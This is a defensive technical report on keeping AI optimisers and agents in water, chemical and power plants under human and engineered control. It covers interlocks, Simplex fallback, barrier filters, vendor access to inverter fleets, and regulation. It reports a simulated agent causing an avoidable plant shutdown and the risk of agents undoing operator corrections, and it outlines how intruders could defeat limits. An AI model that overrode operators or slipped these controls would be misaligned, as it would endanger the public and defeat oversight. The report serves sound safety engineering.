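An operator who had to approve a dose every five minutes would approve 288 a day. At 30 seconds each, this would take her 2.4 hours, and her answer would nearly always be the same. On a one-minute cycle, it would take 12 hours a day. The programmers who found hidden defects needed more than ten minutes per task, which is longer than either cycle.

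CISA advises caution when AI controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggests setting thresholds for involving a person. The works could let the optimiser set any dose from 0.85 to 1.05 mg/L and require the operator's approval for doses outside that range, with automatic bounds as a backstop.

The works also has to decide what happens if she doesn't answer. If the request is for a new model version, the works can safely treat silence as a refusal. But refusing a higher dose during a storm could leave the water without chlorine, so the works might let the optimiser raise the dose to a second approved limit while an alarm alerts staff. An emergency stop should need no approval, but restarting the equipment afterwards should.

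## Limits that hold whoever gives the command

A harmful command can come from a real identity with the right permissions and two approvals. A thief may be using the process engineer's login, or both approvers may miss the same wrong number. CISA's zero-trust guidance starts from the assumption that an intruder is already inside. The last defence therefore has to act on the command or the physical process, and work the same way whether the command comes from the shift operator, an AI agent or a thief using either one's credential.

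Learned controllers need such limits even when there is no intruder. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a controller will respect temperature, concentration or valve limits, either while it learns or afterwards (*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, 2025).

### Limits built into the equipment

The hardest limits to attack contain no software. Suppose the dosing pump at the water works can deliver at most 1,250 grams of chlorine an hour, which is 3 mg/L at the average flow of 417 cubic metres an hour. Nobody can raise the pump's maximum output by logging in.

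However, a pump's size limits only the grams it delivers per hour, and the dose in milligrams per litre also depends on the water flow. At half the average flow, the same pump at full speed would give 6 mg/L and leave a residual of 5.5 mg/L, above the 4 mg/L that American rules allow as a yearly average. A flow switch wired into the pump's power supply could cut the pump off when the flow is low. A small pump can also supply too little when the flow is high. At 50% above the average flow, this one could supply only 2.0 mg/L, less than the 2.45 mg/L needed in the flood described earlier.

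A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes the spring holding it shut. An intruder on the network can order every pump to full speed but can't stop the relief valve from opening. Someone on site can still do so by tightening the spring or closing another valve in front of it.

### Interlocks and safety systems

An interlock blocks or forces an action when a measurement crosses a threshold. The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* has eleven. One cuts the reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 kelvin (about 75 °C). It stays active until the temperature has fallen below 345 kelvin and someone requests a reset. The interlocks read the simulated plant's true state, while the ordinary controllers may rely on a faulty sensor. A real plant would need separate sensors to get that independence.

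Interlocks can only use equipment that works. In the simulation, an interlock can order a vent to open fully, but if a fault limits the vent to 20%, it opens only that far. Interlocks also protect the plant by stopping it, which is costly. When a drum was leaking, one agent lowered the drum's target level, drained it faster and caused a shutdown after about 23 minutes, whereas the plant would have run for 46 minutes with no agent.

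Checking an agent's commands before they reach the plant can avoid some of these stops. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the four language models tested, 13 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. Fixed checks on the agent's authority, evidence and procedure reduced that to 7, although the agent also planned differently in that version. A second call to the same model as a reviewer raised the number to 15. For the three larger models, the fixed checks made little difference, with 7 stops each before and 5 to 8 after. Each combination ran only once, and the plant simulation paused while the agent computed its response.

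Several laboratories have put fixed checks between an AI agent and real or simulated machines. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a real coating machine on which the operator's panels and the AI agent share one command path, so an interlock that stops one also stops the other. Nobody has tested this setup against a deliberate attack. In *APEXA* (2026), software at an X-ray facility checks position, speed and duration before any motor command. It behaved the same way with four AI models, though only on simulated motors. The air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep* also checks whether a person has recently changed a setting, which helps keep the agent from undoing an operator's correction.

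For more serious hazards, a plant relies on its safety instrumented system. This is still a computer system, and the Triton intruders reached one through the workstation used to program it. The safety system therefore needs its own network, accounts and workstation, and the AI should have no write access to any of them. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and says a language model should never have the authority to execute commands. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design in which an AI has a fixed time to find a safe response to a fault, after which the safety system takes over.

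### Key switches and one-way links

Many industrial controllers have a key switch with one position for running and another for accepting new programs. If the works leaves the dosing controller in "run" and locks the key away, someone who steals the controls engineer's password can't replace the program over the network. But the engineer then has to drive to the site for every program change, even at night.

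A key switch usually doesn't block setpoint changes, because the controller has to accept them while it runs. On some controllers, the switch only sends a signal that the firmware reads, so altered firmware could ignore it. The switch also gives no protection if staff leave the key in the programming position, so an alarm for that position should keep sounding until someone turns the key back.

A one-way link, or data diode, lets data leave the control network and nothing return. It typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. CISA recommends one-way transfer when data for AI has to cross into business networks, so that the AI system doesn't become a permanent route into the plant. A vendor's cloud service can forecast pump failures over such a link, but an optimiser in the same cloud couldn't send back a dosing instruction. To have both automatic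 dosing and a one-way link, the works has to run the optimiser inside the control network and bring in new models by another route, which then needs guarding.

### Falling back to conventional control

CISA wants plants to have a threshold for leaving AI control and a plan for bypassing or replacing the AI. The water works could return to a fixed dose of 0.95 mg/L, with the controller still adjusting the pump to the flow. The switch must not depend on the optimiser, so it belongs in the controller or on the control-room wall.

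*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic fallback for a learned controller of hotel cooling valves. Software with no learned parts limits each valve to moving 10 percentage points every five minutes, so going from fully closed to fully open takes at least 50 minutes. The limit is measured from the last command the valve received, whoever sent it, which prevents a jump when control passes from the building's own system to the AI. The controller automatically loses authority when its measured violation rate reaches 60%. That may be tolerable for hotel rooms, but a water works would need a far stricter threshold. The controller has only run in "shadow" mode on 104 units, with its commands logged but never carried out, so its effect on a real building is unknown.

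### Runtime assurance

Engineers can prove that a simple controller stays within its limits, but they usually can't prove this for a large learned one. Runtime assurance uses both. The learned controller runs the process while a monitor checks whether the process is nearing an unsafe state. If it is, a switch transfers control to the simple, verified controller. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it is meant to limit the learned controller's authority without requiring engineers to verify the entire controller.

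The system must switch to the backup early enough for the backup to succeed. For example, suppose a water tank has a 5 m limit and its level can rise by 0.05 m a minute. If the monitor checks once a minute and the inlet valve needs four minutes to close, the level could rise another 0.25 m after the last safe reading. The backup must therefore take over at 4.75 m.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, because an alarm alone doesn't control anything. It also warns that a safety filter fed by the same corrupted data as the AI can fail at the same time. If both read the same stuck level sensor, for example, neither will react to rising water.

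### The barrier rule

A barrier rule slows the process down as it approaches a limit, so that control doesn't have to change hands suddenly. Let h be the distance to the limit. The rule is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now),

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. Each step may use up no more than the fraction γ of the remaining distance. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a filter applies the rule by replacing the AI's command with the closest one that satisfies it.

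With the tank at 4.5 m, h is 0.5 m. If γ is 0.2, the next h must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 m, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 m, to 4.6 m. If the AI's command would raise the level by 0.25 m, the filter reduces the rise to 0.1 m. The next step may add at most 0.08 m and the one after that 0.064 m, so the level gets ever closer to 5 m without reaching it. With γ = 1, the AI could raise the level to the limit in one step. A smaller γ makes the filter more conservative but leaves part of the tank unused for longer.

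The filter has to predict the next level, and small errors matter. Suppose a leaking inlet valve adds 2 cm at every step and the prediction omits it. If the AI keeps requesting the largest permitted rise, the level passes 5 m on the ninth step and settles at 5.1 m, where the leak cancels the 2 cm drop that the filter commands at each step. Setting the limit in the rule to 4.9 m would keep the real level below 5 m. The rule also works only if a safe command exists, and none does if the inlet is stuck open and the outlet is blocked.

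*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists two further drawbacks of barrier filters. They can "chatter", or switch rapidly near the limit, and they need a new calculation at every step. The paper favors the Simplex arrangement for equipment with little computing power.

### Tests of safety filters

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tested safety filters on a simulation of four connected water tanks. One deliberately crude controller ran at full power for 50 steps and then switched off. Without a filter, it broke the limits in 93.63% of steps. A conventional filter that predicts from a model of the tanks cut this to zero, and so did two filters trained by reinforcement learning.

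The team's learned filter interfered more with the controller than the conventional filter did. In a test with heavy random noise in the commands, the unfiltered controller broke the limits in 49% of steps, while all three filters again prevented every violation. The conventional filter changed the commands by a total of 9.26 (the sum of the squared changes), the team's filter by 25.27, and a plain neural network by 54.85. The team's filter needed less than a hundredth of the conventional filter's computation. But here the filter was learned and the controller was not, so somebody has to verify the filter. Yin and colleagues offer a mathematical test for that, which assumes that the process responds linearly.

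A software limit may also fail to hold at every step. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for a controller that learns how a process behaves while running it. The filter can break its stability condition, at a penalty, so that it always has an answer. The safety guarantee covers only the steps at which the filter meets the condition, and a plant should sound an alarm whenever it doesn't.

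A test on a simulated power grid was less successful. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, forced a power line out of service and counted how long each controller kept the grid running. The filter simulated each command one step ahead and rejected any that would overload a line. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading (limit 1.0) | Commands rejected per run |
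|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned controller with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled survival, but lines still exceeded their limit, probably because the filter replaced rejected commands with no action, which can leave another line overloaded after an outage. The filter did not visibly reduce performance under normal conditions, where the filtered controller scored higher than the unfiltered one. These numbers may be unreliable, because the paper still contains placeholder text where its charts should be.

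### Protecting the water works from too little chlorine

The 3 mg/L pump helps prevent overdosing but doesn't stop someone from setting the dose to zero, which needs a different protection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes limits on a controller's actions, which designers can guarantee by construction, from limits on future sensor readings, which a controller can only predict. The pump's output is an action, but the chlorine residual is a sensor reading that also depends on the river, so the works has to measure it.

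An independent sensor where water enters the storage tank could trigger the following responses. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Residual entering the tank | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 mg/L for 5 minutes | Alarm in the control room |
| Below 0.30 mg/L for 10 minutes | The optimiser loses control and the dose returns to 0.95 mg/L |
| Below 0.20 mg/L for 20 minutes | The valve into the tank closes |

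If the maintenance agent halved the sensor scaling, as in the earlier example, the independent sensor would detect the low residual and restore the normal dose after ten minutes. The same would happen if an altered objective removed the residual altogether. If the pump had stopped and the fixed dose had no effect, the valve would close ten minutes later. By then the residual in a well-mixed tank would have dropped only from 0.45 to about 0.41 mg/L.

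Closing the valve keeps the water safe, but customers have a supply only until the tank runs dry. A false low reading would also close the valve, so a dirty probe or a malicious technician could stop the waterworks. Using three probes and closing the valve only when at least two read low would make a false closure much less likely. If each probe independently gave a false low reading on 1% of days, at least two would do so on about 0.03% of days. That protection would be lost if one technician cleaned all three with the wrong solution.

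The probes should connect directly to the relay that closes the valve. The historian and the optimiser can receive copies of the readings, but neither should be able to send anything back.

### Harm within the limits

Slow damage can pass every one of these checks. If the optimiser dosed 1.5 mg/L all year, the pump, the dose range and the low-residual sensor would not stop it. The works would use 5.5 kg more chlorine a day, and the water would contain more of the by-products that chlorine forms with organic matter, some of which may harm people who drink the water for years. A monthly limit on total chlorine would catch this, and a clerk might also notice the extra 165 kg bought each month.

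A filter also protects only the quantities written into it. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a barrier filter on six simulated control tasks. The filtered controller never broke a limit that had its own barrier, but it broke limits on speed, angle and turning rate that had none. Controllers trained with a penalty for every limit broke none of them. The coating machine's interlocks have a similar gap. They protect the equipment but have no model of the coating, so staff have to inspect the product separately. At the water works, a perfect chlorine limit would not stop someone from turning off the coagulant.

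False data remains a danger wherever a limit depends on a measurement. Separate probes protect against an intruder who alters the optimiser's readings, but not against someone who can reach the probes or feed them clean tap water.

### Who may change the limits

A barrier rule with its limit set at 6 m instead of 5 m will let the tank overflow. It therefore matters who can change each limit, although changing a physical limit requires someone to come to the site. The table shows which identities the works should bar from changing each limit.

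| Limit | How someone could defeat it | Identities to keep away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pump size and flow switch | Fit a larger pump or bypass the switch | Everyone working remotely |
| Residual probes and automatic stop | Recalibrate the probes or change the thresholds | Optimiser account, maintenance agent, sensor-data account, the optimiser's vendor |
| Dose range and barrier settings | Edit a few numbers | The same four, and whoever sets the optimiser's objective |
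| Key switch | Leave it in the programming position | Anyone who can load programs remotely |
| Safety system's accounts | Create a new account or reset a password | Identity administrator for the ordinary control system |

This would change two arrangements at the works. The process engineer currently sets both the optimiser's objective and its dose range, so a thief with her login could weaken the objective and widen the range. Someone else, such as the operations manager, should set the dose range. The works also needs a ninth identity, a safety engineer who maintains the probes and the automatic stop and whose account is in a separate directory.

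A small works may have only one engineer to look after both the optimiser and its limits, and giving her two logins adds little if she uses both on one laptop. The works could instead keep the limits in a controller with a key switch and have the shift operator hold the key. The engineer could still change a limit, but she would have to come in and ask the operator for the key.

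## Vendors, cloud services and fleets controlled from one account

The shift operator at the water works can protect a limit by holding the key to its controller, but she can't protect a setting that a supplier changes from another city. Suppose the works bought its optimiser from a company that serves 200 water works and installs new model versions through one cloud account. A bad version, or a thief with that account, could lower the chlorine at all 200 on the same afternoon. A works with an ordinary fault can borrow staff, water or a spare pump from its neighbours, but after a bad update the neighbours would have the same problem and would all need the supplier's support at once.

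### Who can reach the equipment from outside

Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which CISA notes may need an internet connection to work. Buying such a device may give an outside identity authority over it, even though nobody at the plant created an account.

Outside control is particularly well documented in solar power. Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to the alternating current that the grid uses. In *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the engineering consultancy DNV examined who can reach Europe's inverters. The table shows the usual pattern of access.

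| Outside party | Rooftop and small commercial systems | Large solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Commands, settings and firmware | Usually no direct access once the farm is running, but still supplies firmware |
| Installer | Generally the systems it installed | Usually none once the farm is running |
| Aggregator, which runs many small systems as one power plant | Control of output | Control of output |
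| Other services, such as smart-home apps | Often full access | Generally none |

About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on rooftops, so most of it is in the column where outsiders have more access. The other companies generally connect through the manufacturer's cloud service, so the manufacturer decides what each of them may do. DNV assumes the worst case, in which anyone with remote access can send commands, change settings and install software. Many brands restrict what remote users can do, but DNV found no regulation that required it.

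### How small inverters add up to 3 GW

A home inverter of 5 kW is trivial to a grid operator, but 600,000 of them are not:

600,000 × 5 kW = 3,000,000 kW = 3 GW

According to SolarPower Europe, the European grid requires a control reserve of 3 GW. The report estimates that losing about 10 GW would most likely set off a chain of outages. Local limits don't protect against this, because shutting down is normal for an inverter, which stops producing every sunset, and an interlock on one roof can't detect that 599,999 other inverters have switched off at the same time.

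The 3 GW figure is a planning figure, not the exact point at which the grid fails. In 2023 two French nuclear reactors tripped together, removing 2.66 GW, and the grid's frequency fell only from 50 to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which customers lose power automatically. But Spain's grid collapsed after a drop of 2.2 GW, according to *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, a European Parliament question to the Commission. The size of a loss is therefore not the only thing that matters. Inverters also affect local voltage, and DNV found that sudden voltage changes could trip the protection on other equipment. DNV keeps the detailed simulations confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

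The example also assumes full sun. At half output, removing 3 GW would take 1.2 million inverters, and at night the inverters would have no solar output to remove.

Several companies can reach far more than 3 GW. Huawei shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe between 2015 and 2023. If 70% are online, as DNV assumes, Huawei can reach about 80 GW, and 3 GW is less than 4% of that. On the same assumption, five other manufacturers can each reach more than 10 GW: Sungrow and GoodWe (both Chinese), SMA (German), SolarEdge (Israeli) and Fronius (Austrian).

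About 430,000 electric cars charging at 7 kW each draw 3 GW, and a company that can pause their charging can remove that demand at once.

Robots pose a different problem because a single hijacked robot can injure someone nearby. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), restricted foreign-made advanced robots on 28 July, citing a government finding that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" them. The notice contains no example of this. Local safeguards such as an emergency stop still work on robots, regardless of the fleet's size.

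### Weak accounts on solar platforms

Researchers and intruders have already found ways into systems that manage many solar sites. SolarPower Europe describes these four cases.

| Case | Weakness | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarman, a cloud platform tested by the security company Bitdefender | Flaws that let an outsider take over any account | About 200 GW | A research finding, with no attack described |
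| Lithuania, 2024 | Stolen logins to a solar management portal | 22 client sites | A pro-Russian group published the logins but didn't use them for a further attack |
| Romania, 2023 | Customers used installers' logins | Not given | Customers switched off a voltage function so that they could sell more power |
| Contec monitoring devices, 2024 | A software flaw that let outsiders run their own programs | About 800 devices | Criminals used the devices to hide thefts from bank accounts |

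Solarman is by far the most serious of these. Its 200 GW is presumably spread over many separate grids, but 3 GW is only 1.5% of that total. The report's summary of the research doesn't mention whether Solarman has repaired the flaws. The Romanian case interfered most directly with a grid, because the utilities could no longer reduce those customers' output when voltage was high. An installer's login that had spread to customers was enough to cause this, without a skilled intruder.

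None of the four cases caused a blackout. In the Polish attack of December 2025, the intruders wrecked equipment at individual farms and didn't command a whole fleet through its manufacturer. The evidence shows that platform accounts can be weak and that some give access to enormous capacity, but nobody has yet used one to bring down a grid.

### Why operators and vendors want remote access

Manufacturers use remote access to fix security flaws, diagnose faults and add features, and aggregators need it to adjust thousands of home systems to the grid's needs. Christoph Podewils, who heads a group of European solar manufacturers, told DW that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". Companies normally use such functions for safety or to stabilise the grid.

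The alternative is to send technicians. If each updates eight homes a day, visiting 600,000 homes takes 75,000 working days, or a year's work for 300 people. A flaw intruders were already exploiting would stay open for most of that time. A water works has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the only person who understands its optimiser may work for the vendor, several hours away. A ban on all remote access would delay repairs, and staff who needed help quickly might fit an unofficial modem.

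### Keeping the connection under local control

CISA reports that intruders have exploited unrestricted remote access granted to vendors. A staffed site can address this by opening and closing every session itself. The jump host and maintenance window described earlier handle routine sessions, but the shift operator also needs a button that ends a session early. The button should cut the connection rather than send the vendor's software a request to log out, because an intruder who controls that software can ignore the request.

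Vendors can do much of their work, such as forecasting pump failures, with only data from the plant. CISA encourages plants to push data out to AI systems without giving those systems standing access to the control network. If the link isn't truly one-way, engineers have to check that nothing comes back over it. Many internet-connected devices open an outgoing connection to a cloud service and then accept commands over it, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop those commands.

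Much of the rest depends on the contract. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over when AI features are on. The vendor should also say where its models are hosted and tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A right to switch off the AI is of little use if the pump stops working without it, so the works should disconnect the vendor for a day to see what fails.

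In the German wind industry, intruders attacked Nordex, a turbine manufacturer, in March 2022 and Deutsche Windtechnik, a maintenance company, in April. SolarPower Europe reports that both companies immediately cut their remote connections to wind farms. The farms kept running because neither company operated them.

Homes are harder to protect this way. Nobody is on duty to open a session, and some manufacturers limit the warranty on inverters that are offline. Most owners also couldn't judge whether an update was safe. Protection has to come from the device's design and from rules for the companies that command it.

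### Updates signed by several parties and released in stages

Anyone who can replace an inverter's firmware can make the inverter do anything its hardware allows, so the right to send updates is at least as powerful as the right to send commands. A supplier that can replace an optimiser's model has the same power over the optimiser, within any limits the site enforces separately. CISA warns that intruders have compromised updates from trusted vendors.

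A device normally installs any update that carries the vendor's digital signature. If someone steals the signing key, every device in the fleet will accept the thief's software. A safer design requires signatures from several parties, for example the vendor's developers, a separate release team and an outside laboratory, each with its own key. For the optimiser, the process engineer could add the last signature, but only after the works had tested the new model.

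A third party's signature on an update helps only if the signer has examined the update. DNV considers a full source code review necessary to find hidden malicious functions, but often infeasible. The manufacturer would have to reveal its intellectual property, and the reviewer would have to repeat the work for every update. A laboratory that only confirms where the file came from would also approve a malicious update from a dishonest manufacturer.

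Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from mistakes. The fleet of 600,000 inverters could receive it as follows:

| Stage | Inverters updated so far | Capacity at risk |
|---|---|---|
| First 1% | 6,000 | 30 MW |
| First 10% | 60,000 | 300 MW |
| Whole fleet | 600,000 | 3 GW |

If the vendor updates inverters in stages and the first 6,000 start to fail, it can stop after losing 1% of the reserve. Staging is much weaker against deliberate sabotage, since DNV notes that malicious firmware could stay inactive until a chosen date or grid condition. Such firmware would pass every stage and then act everywhere at once. Staging also does nothing against a thief whose stolen account can skip the waiting periods, so a different person should have to approve each stage.

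The main drawback of staged updates is that they delay urgent fixes. If the vendor waits a week between stages, 90% of the fleet keeps a known flaw for two weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to wait only hours between stages when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

### Caps on how much one account can move

The most direct way to address the problem of scale is to limit how much power one account can change in a given time. With a cap of 300 MW every 15 minutes, a thief with one account could remove a tenth of the 3 GW reserve immediately, but would need two and a quarter hours to remove all of it. Grid operators could use that time to start other power stations and have the account disabled. DNV's risk scores reflect the value of this delay by rating a sudden disruption as worse than a gradual one of the same size.

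The cap should count changes in power rather than the size of the equipment, because a 5 kW battery that switches from charging to discharging changes the balance by 10 kW. It should also apply to the combined total of all the accounts that one person or company controls, since ten accounts capped at 300 MW each can together change the balance by 3 GW. If one administrator can reset the passwords of all ten, they should be treated as a single account.

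An attacker who takes over the manufacturer's cloud could remove a cap that exists only in the cloud's software. The inverters could instead limit the rate themselves, with each waiting a random time of up to an hour before obeying a routine remote command. If all 600,000 were told to switch off, they would then do so at about 50 MW a minute. New firmware could remove that delay, which is another reason to guard updates closely.

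Caps conflict with some reasons for controlling a fleet. Aggregators earn money partly by responding quickly, and a grid operator may need thousands of inverters to cut their output within seconds. Emergency orders could use a separate channel, with its own credentials and a second approver where time allows. That channel would become the most valuable target for attackers, so few people should have access to it.

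### Restrictions on foreign suppliers

Governments have mostly responded by restricting who may supply the equipment. In April 2026 the European Commission barred EU funding for solar, wind and storage projects that use inverters from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (ESS News, *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS*, 2026). The Commission kept its 1 November deadline despite warnings from investors and the industry (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026).

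The rules may still change. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft under which suppliers would be judged individually. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that in October an expert group advising the Commission recommended restrictions on components and software from high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market.

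The United States went further in July, when the FCC stopped authorising new models of foreign-made inverters. Companies can't import or sell a new model without that authorisation, though Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, notes that models already authorised are unaffected. On 20 August the FCC narrowed the rule to inverters that can feed the grid and have a remote connection, wired or wireless. The change makes sense because an inverter that can't connect to the grid can only do local harm.

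The case for restricting suppliers is that no technical check can fully protect a grid from a manufacturer that turns against it. The manufacturer writes the firmware, holds the keys and runs the cloud service, and its government may be able to force it to cooperate. Erika Langerová, an energy researcher in Prague, called the European measure "basic risk management, not protectionism" in PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026). China allows no remote control of devices in its own networks, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*.

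Nobody has shown that a manufacturer has misused this power. The question in the European Parliament cites reports of undocumented communication devices in Chinese inverters. DNV says its own tests have found no direct evidence of an intentional back door, although manufacturers often add extra connections, such as cellular links, without documenting them well. China's commerce ministry rejects the EU restriction, and Sungrow says it complies with EU rules, according to Euronext's *EU curbs Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*.

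Critics argue that the restrictions miss the more common danger. *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026), an opinion article in pv magazine, argues that attackers use the weakest path they can find, wherever the inverter comes from. DNV's scores give this some support. DNV rates impact, ease and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three ratings. An outsider who steals a manufacturer's access scores 36, and a manufacturer that cooperates in an attack scores 25. DNV puts both in its "high" category and treats them as equivalent, so the difference is only weak evidence.

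The American exemptions are open to a similar objection. *It Happened*, an analysis by the law firm Stoel Rives, observes that the route to an exemption for inverters depends on a commitment to manufacture in the United States rather than on security. A domestic inverter with a default password could therefore qualify. The rule could also have blocked some firmware updates to foreign inverters already in use, leaving known flaws unfixed, but the FCC waived that part for updates that protect consumers.

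The economic effects of the EU's inverter restrictions look moderate, though uneven. Inverters make up about 5% of the cost of a large solar project, and the Commission expects switching suppliers to add less than 2% to the total, according to Euronews (2026). An analyst quoted in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) expects European inverters to cost perhaps 10% to 20% more, which would add at most 1% to the project's cost. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts 3% fewer solar and storage installations in the EU from 2027 to 2030 (*EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment*, 2026) and at least 5% fewer in Central and Eastern Europe (Renewable Energy Magazine, *Wood Mackenzie projects EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast solar and storage*, 2026).

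A more serious weakness is that the EU restriction leaves installed equipment in place. Wood Mackenzie estimates that it will affect a little over 21 GW of inverter demand from 2027 to 2030. Six Chinese vendors already account for more than 219 GW in Europe, according to the parliamentary question. Even if every affected project switched supplier, the existing fleet would be about ten times larger than the capacity affected by the rule. Ryan Davidson, who co-wrote the DNV report, told PV Tech that the measure helps Europe's energy independence but does "very little" for cybersecurity.

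SolarPower Europe prefers to restrict who can control solar equipment. Above a set capacity, only companies in the EU or in countries with equivalent security could control small solar systems as a group or update their firmware. This could protect existing inverters, whoever made them. The association represents the solar industry, which has an interest in keeping cheap equipment available, but its proposal fits the risk more closely than a rule based on where equipment is made. The proposal would still depend on finding every undocumented connection, and a local company would have to inspect the foreign manufacturer's updates before passing them on.

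Lithuania has explored a version in which high-risk manufacturers rely on separate providers for remote maintenance and updates. If one provider served several brands, it could control more capacity than any single manufacturer, so its accounts would need the same caps.

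## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Few of the safeguards described so far are compulsory for a plant like the example water works. Laws on access to control systems mainly cover electricity companies in North America and medium-sized or larger companies in the EU. Industrial standards bind a plant only when a contract or a regulator requires them, and government guides are advisory.

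### The North American grid rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which contain unusually detailed rules on who may access a control system. In the United States they become law when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and 1,673 American organisations must comply, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Bolsters Cyber Defenses for Low-Impact Power Grids*. The standards sort grid computer systems into high, medium and low impact. A power station's systems generally rank as medium only if the station can produce at least 1,500 MW.

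NERC's *CIP-004-7* covers people with access to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that have outside network connections. It has been in effect since January 2024, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. Before granting access, a utility must confirm the person's identity, check seven years of criminal records and provide training. The background checks also apply to contractors and vendors' staff. The utility must verify every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation record, and check at least every 15 months that each account's permissions are still necessary. The standard also sets deadlines for withdrawing access.

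| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone leaves | Remote access and unescorted entry end within 24 hours |
| Someone changes jobs | Access they no longer need ends by the close of the next day |
| A leaver had personal accounts on high-impact systems | 30 days |
| A leaver knew shared passwords for high-impact systems | 30 days, or longer if operating conditions prevent the change |

These deadlines suit routine departures better than hostile ones. An angry former engineer could keep access for up to 24 hours, and the tank at the example works lasts only four. The 30-day deadline for changing shared passwords is less worrying, because by then the leaver has lost remote access and would need another way in.

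CIP-005-7, the current remote-access standard, requires utilities to be able to see which vendor sessions are open and to end them. CIP-003-9 has extended vendor controls to low-impact sites since 1 April 2026, the start date given in ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). The aim was to cover every facility in the main grid, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023).

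FERC approved newer versions of 11 standards in March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), but they are not yet in force. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their start date as 1 April 2028, but the 24-month rule it cites leads to 1 July 2028, which is also the date IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) lists for Ontario.

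Requirements for low-impact sites will take effect last. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved a standard that requires these sites to authenticate remote users, protect their credentials in transit and detect malicious traffic. Ontario will enforce it from July 2029. In comments on the proposal, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky objected that utilities would have to detect intruders but would have no deadline for acting against them. FERC declined to add one, partly because low-impact sites already need incident response plans. The objection still has merit, because an automated intruder can use a stolen password immediately.

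### European law

The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, drinking water, waste water, transport and much of manufacturing. Member states had to apply it from October 2024, though many passed their national laws late. Companies have to control access, manage the security of their suppliers and use multi-factor authentication where appropriate. They must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. NIS2 sets no deadline for closing the account of someone who leaves, so the timing depends on national rules and the company's own judgement.

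The NIS2 directive generally covers companies with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. The example works treats 3.65 million cubic metres a year, which would earn €7.3 million at €2 per cubic metre. With 30 staff, it would fall below both thresholds. It would still be covered if a failure there could seriously affect public health, which is plausible for a town's only water supply.

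The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and protect the system against attacks such as poisoned training data. The organization using the system has to assign a competent person to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for infrastructure systems the developer does this itself.

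The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and by March 2026 both the Parliament and the member states had backed a new start date of 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

It is unclear whether the chlorine optimiser would count as a safety component. It fits the Act's definition, which includes components whose failure endangers health. But the preamble describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A vendor could argue that an optimiser is part of normal operation and therefore not a safety component.

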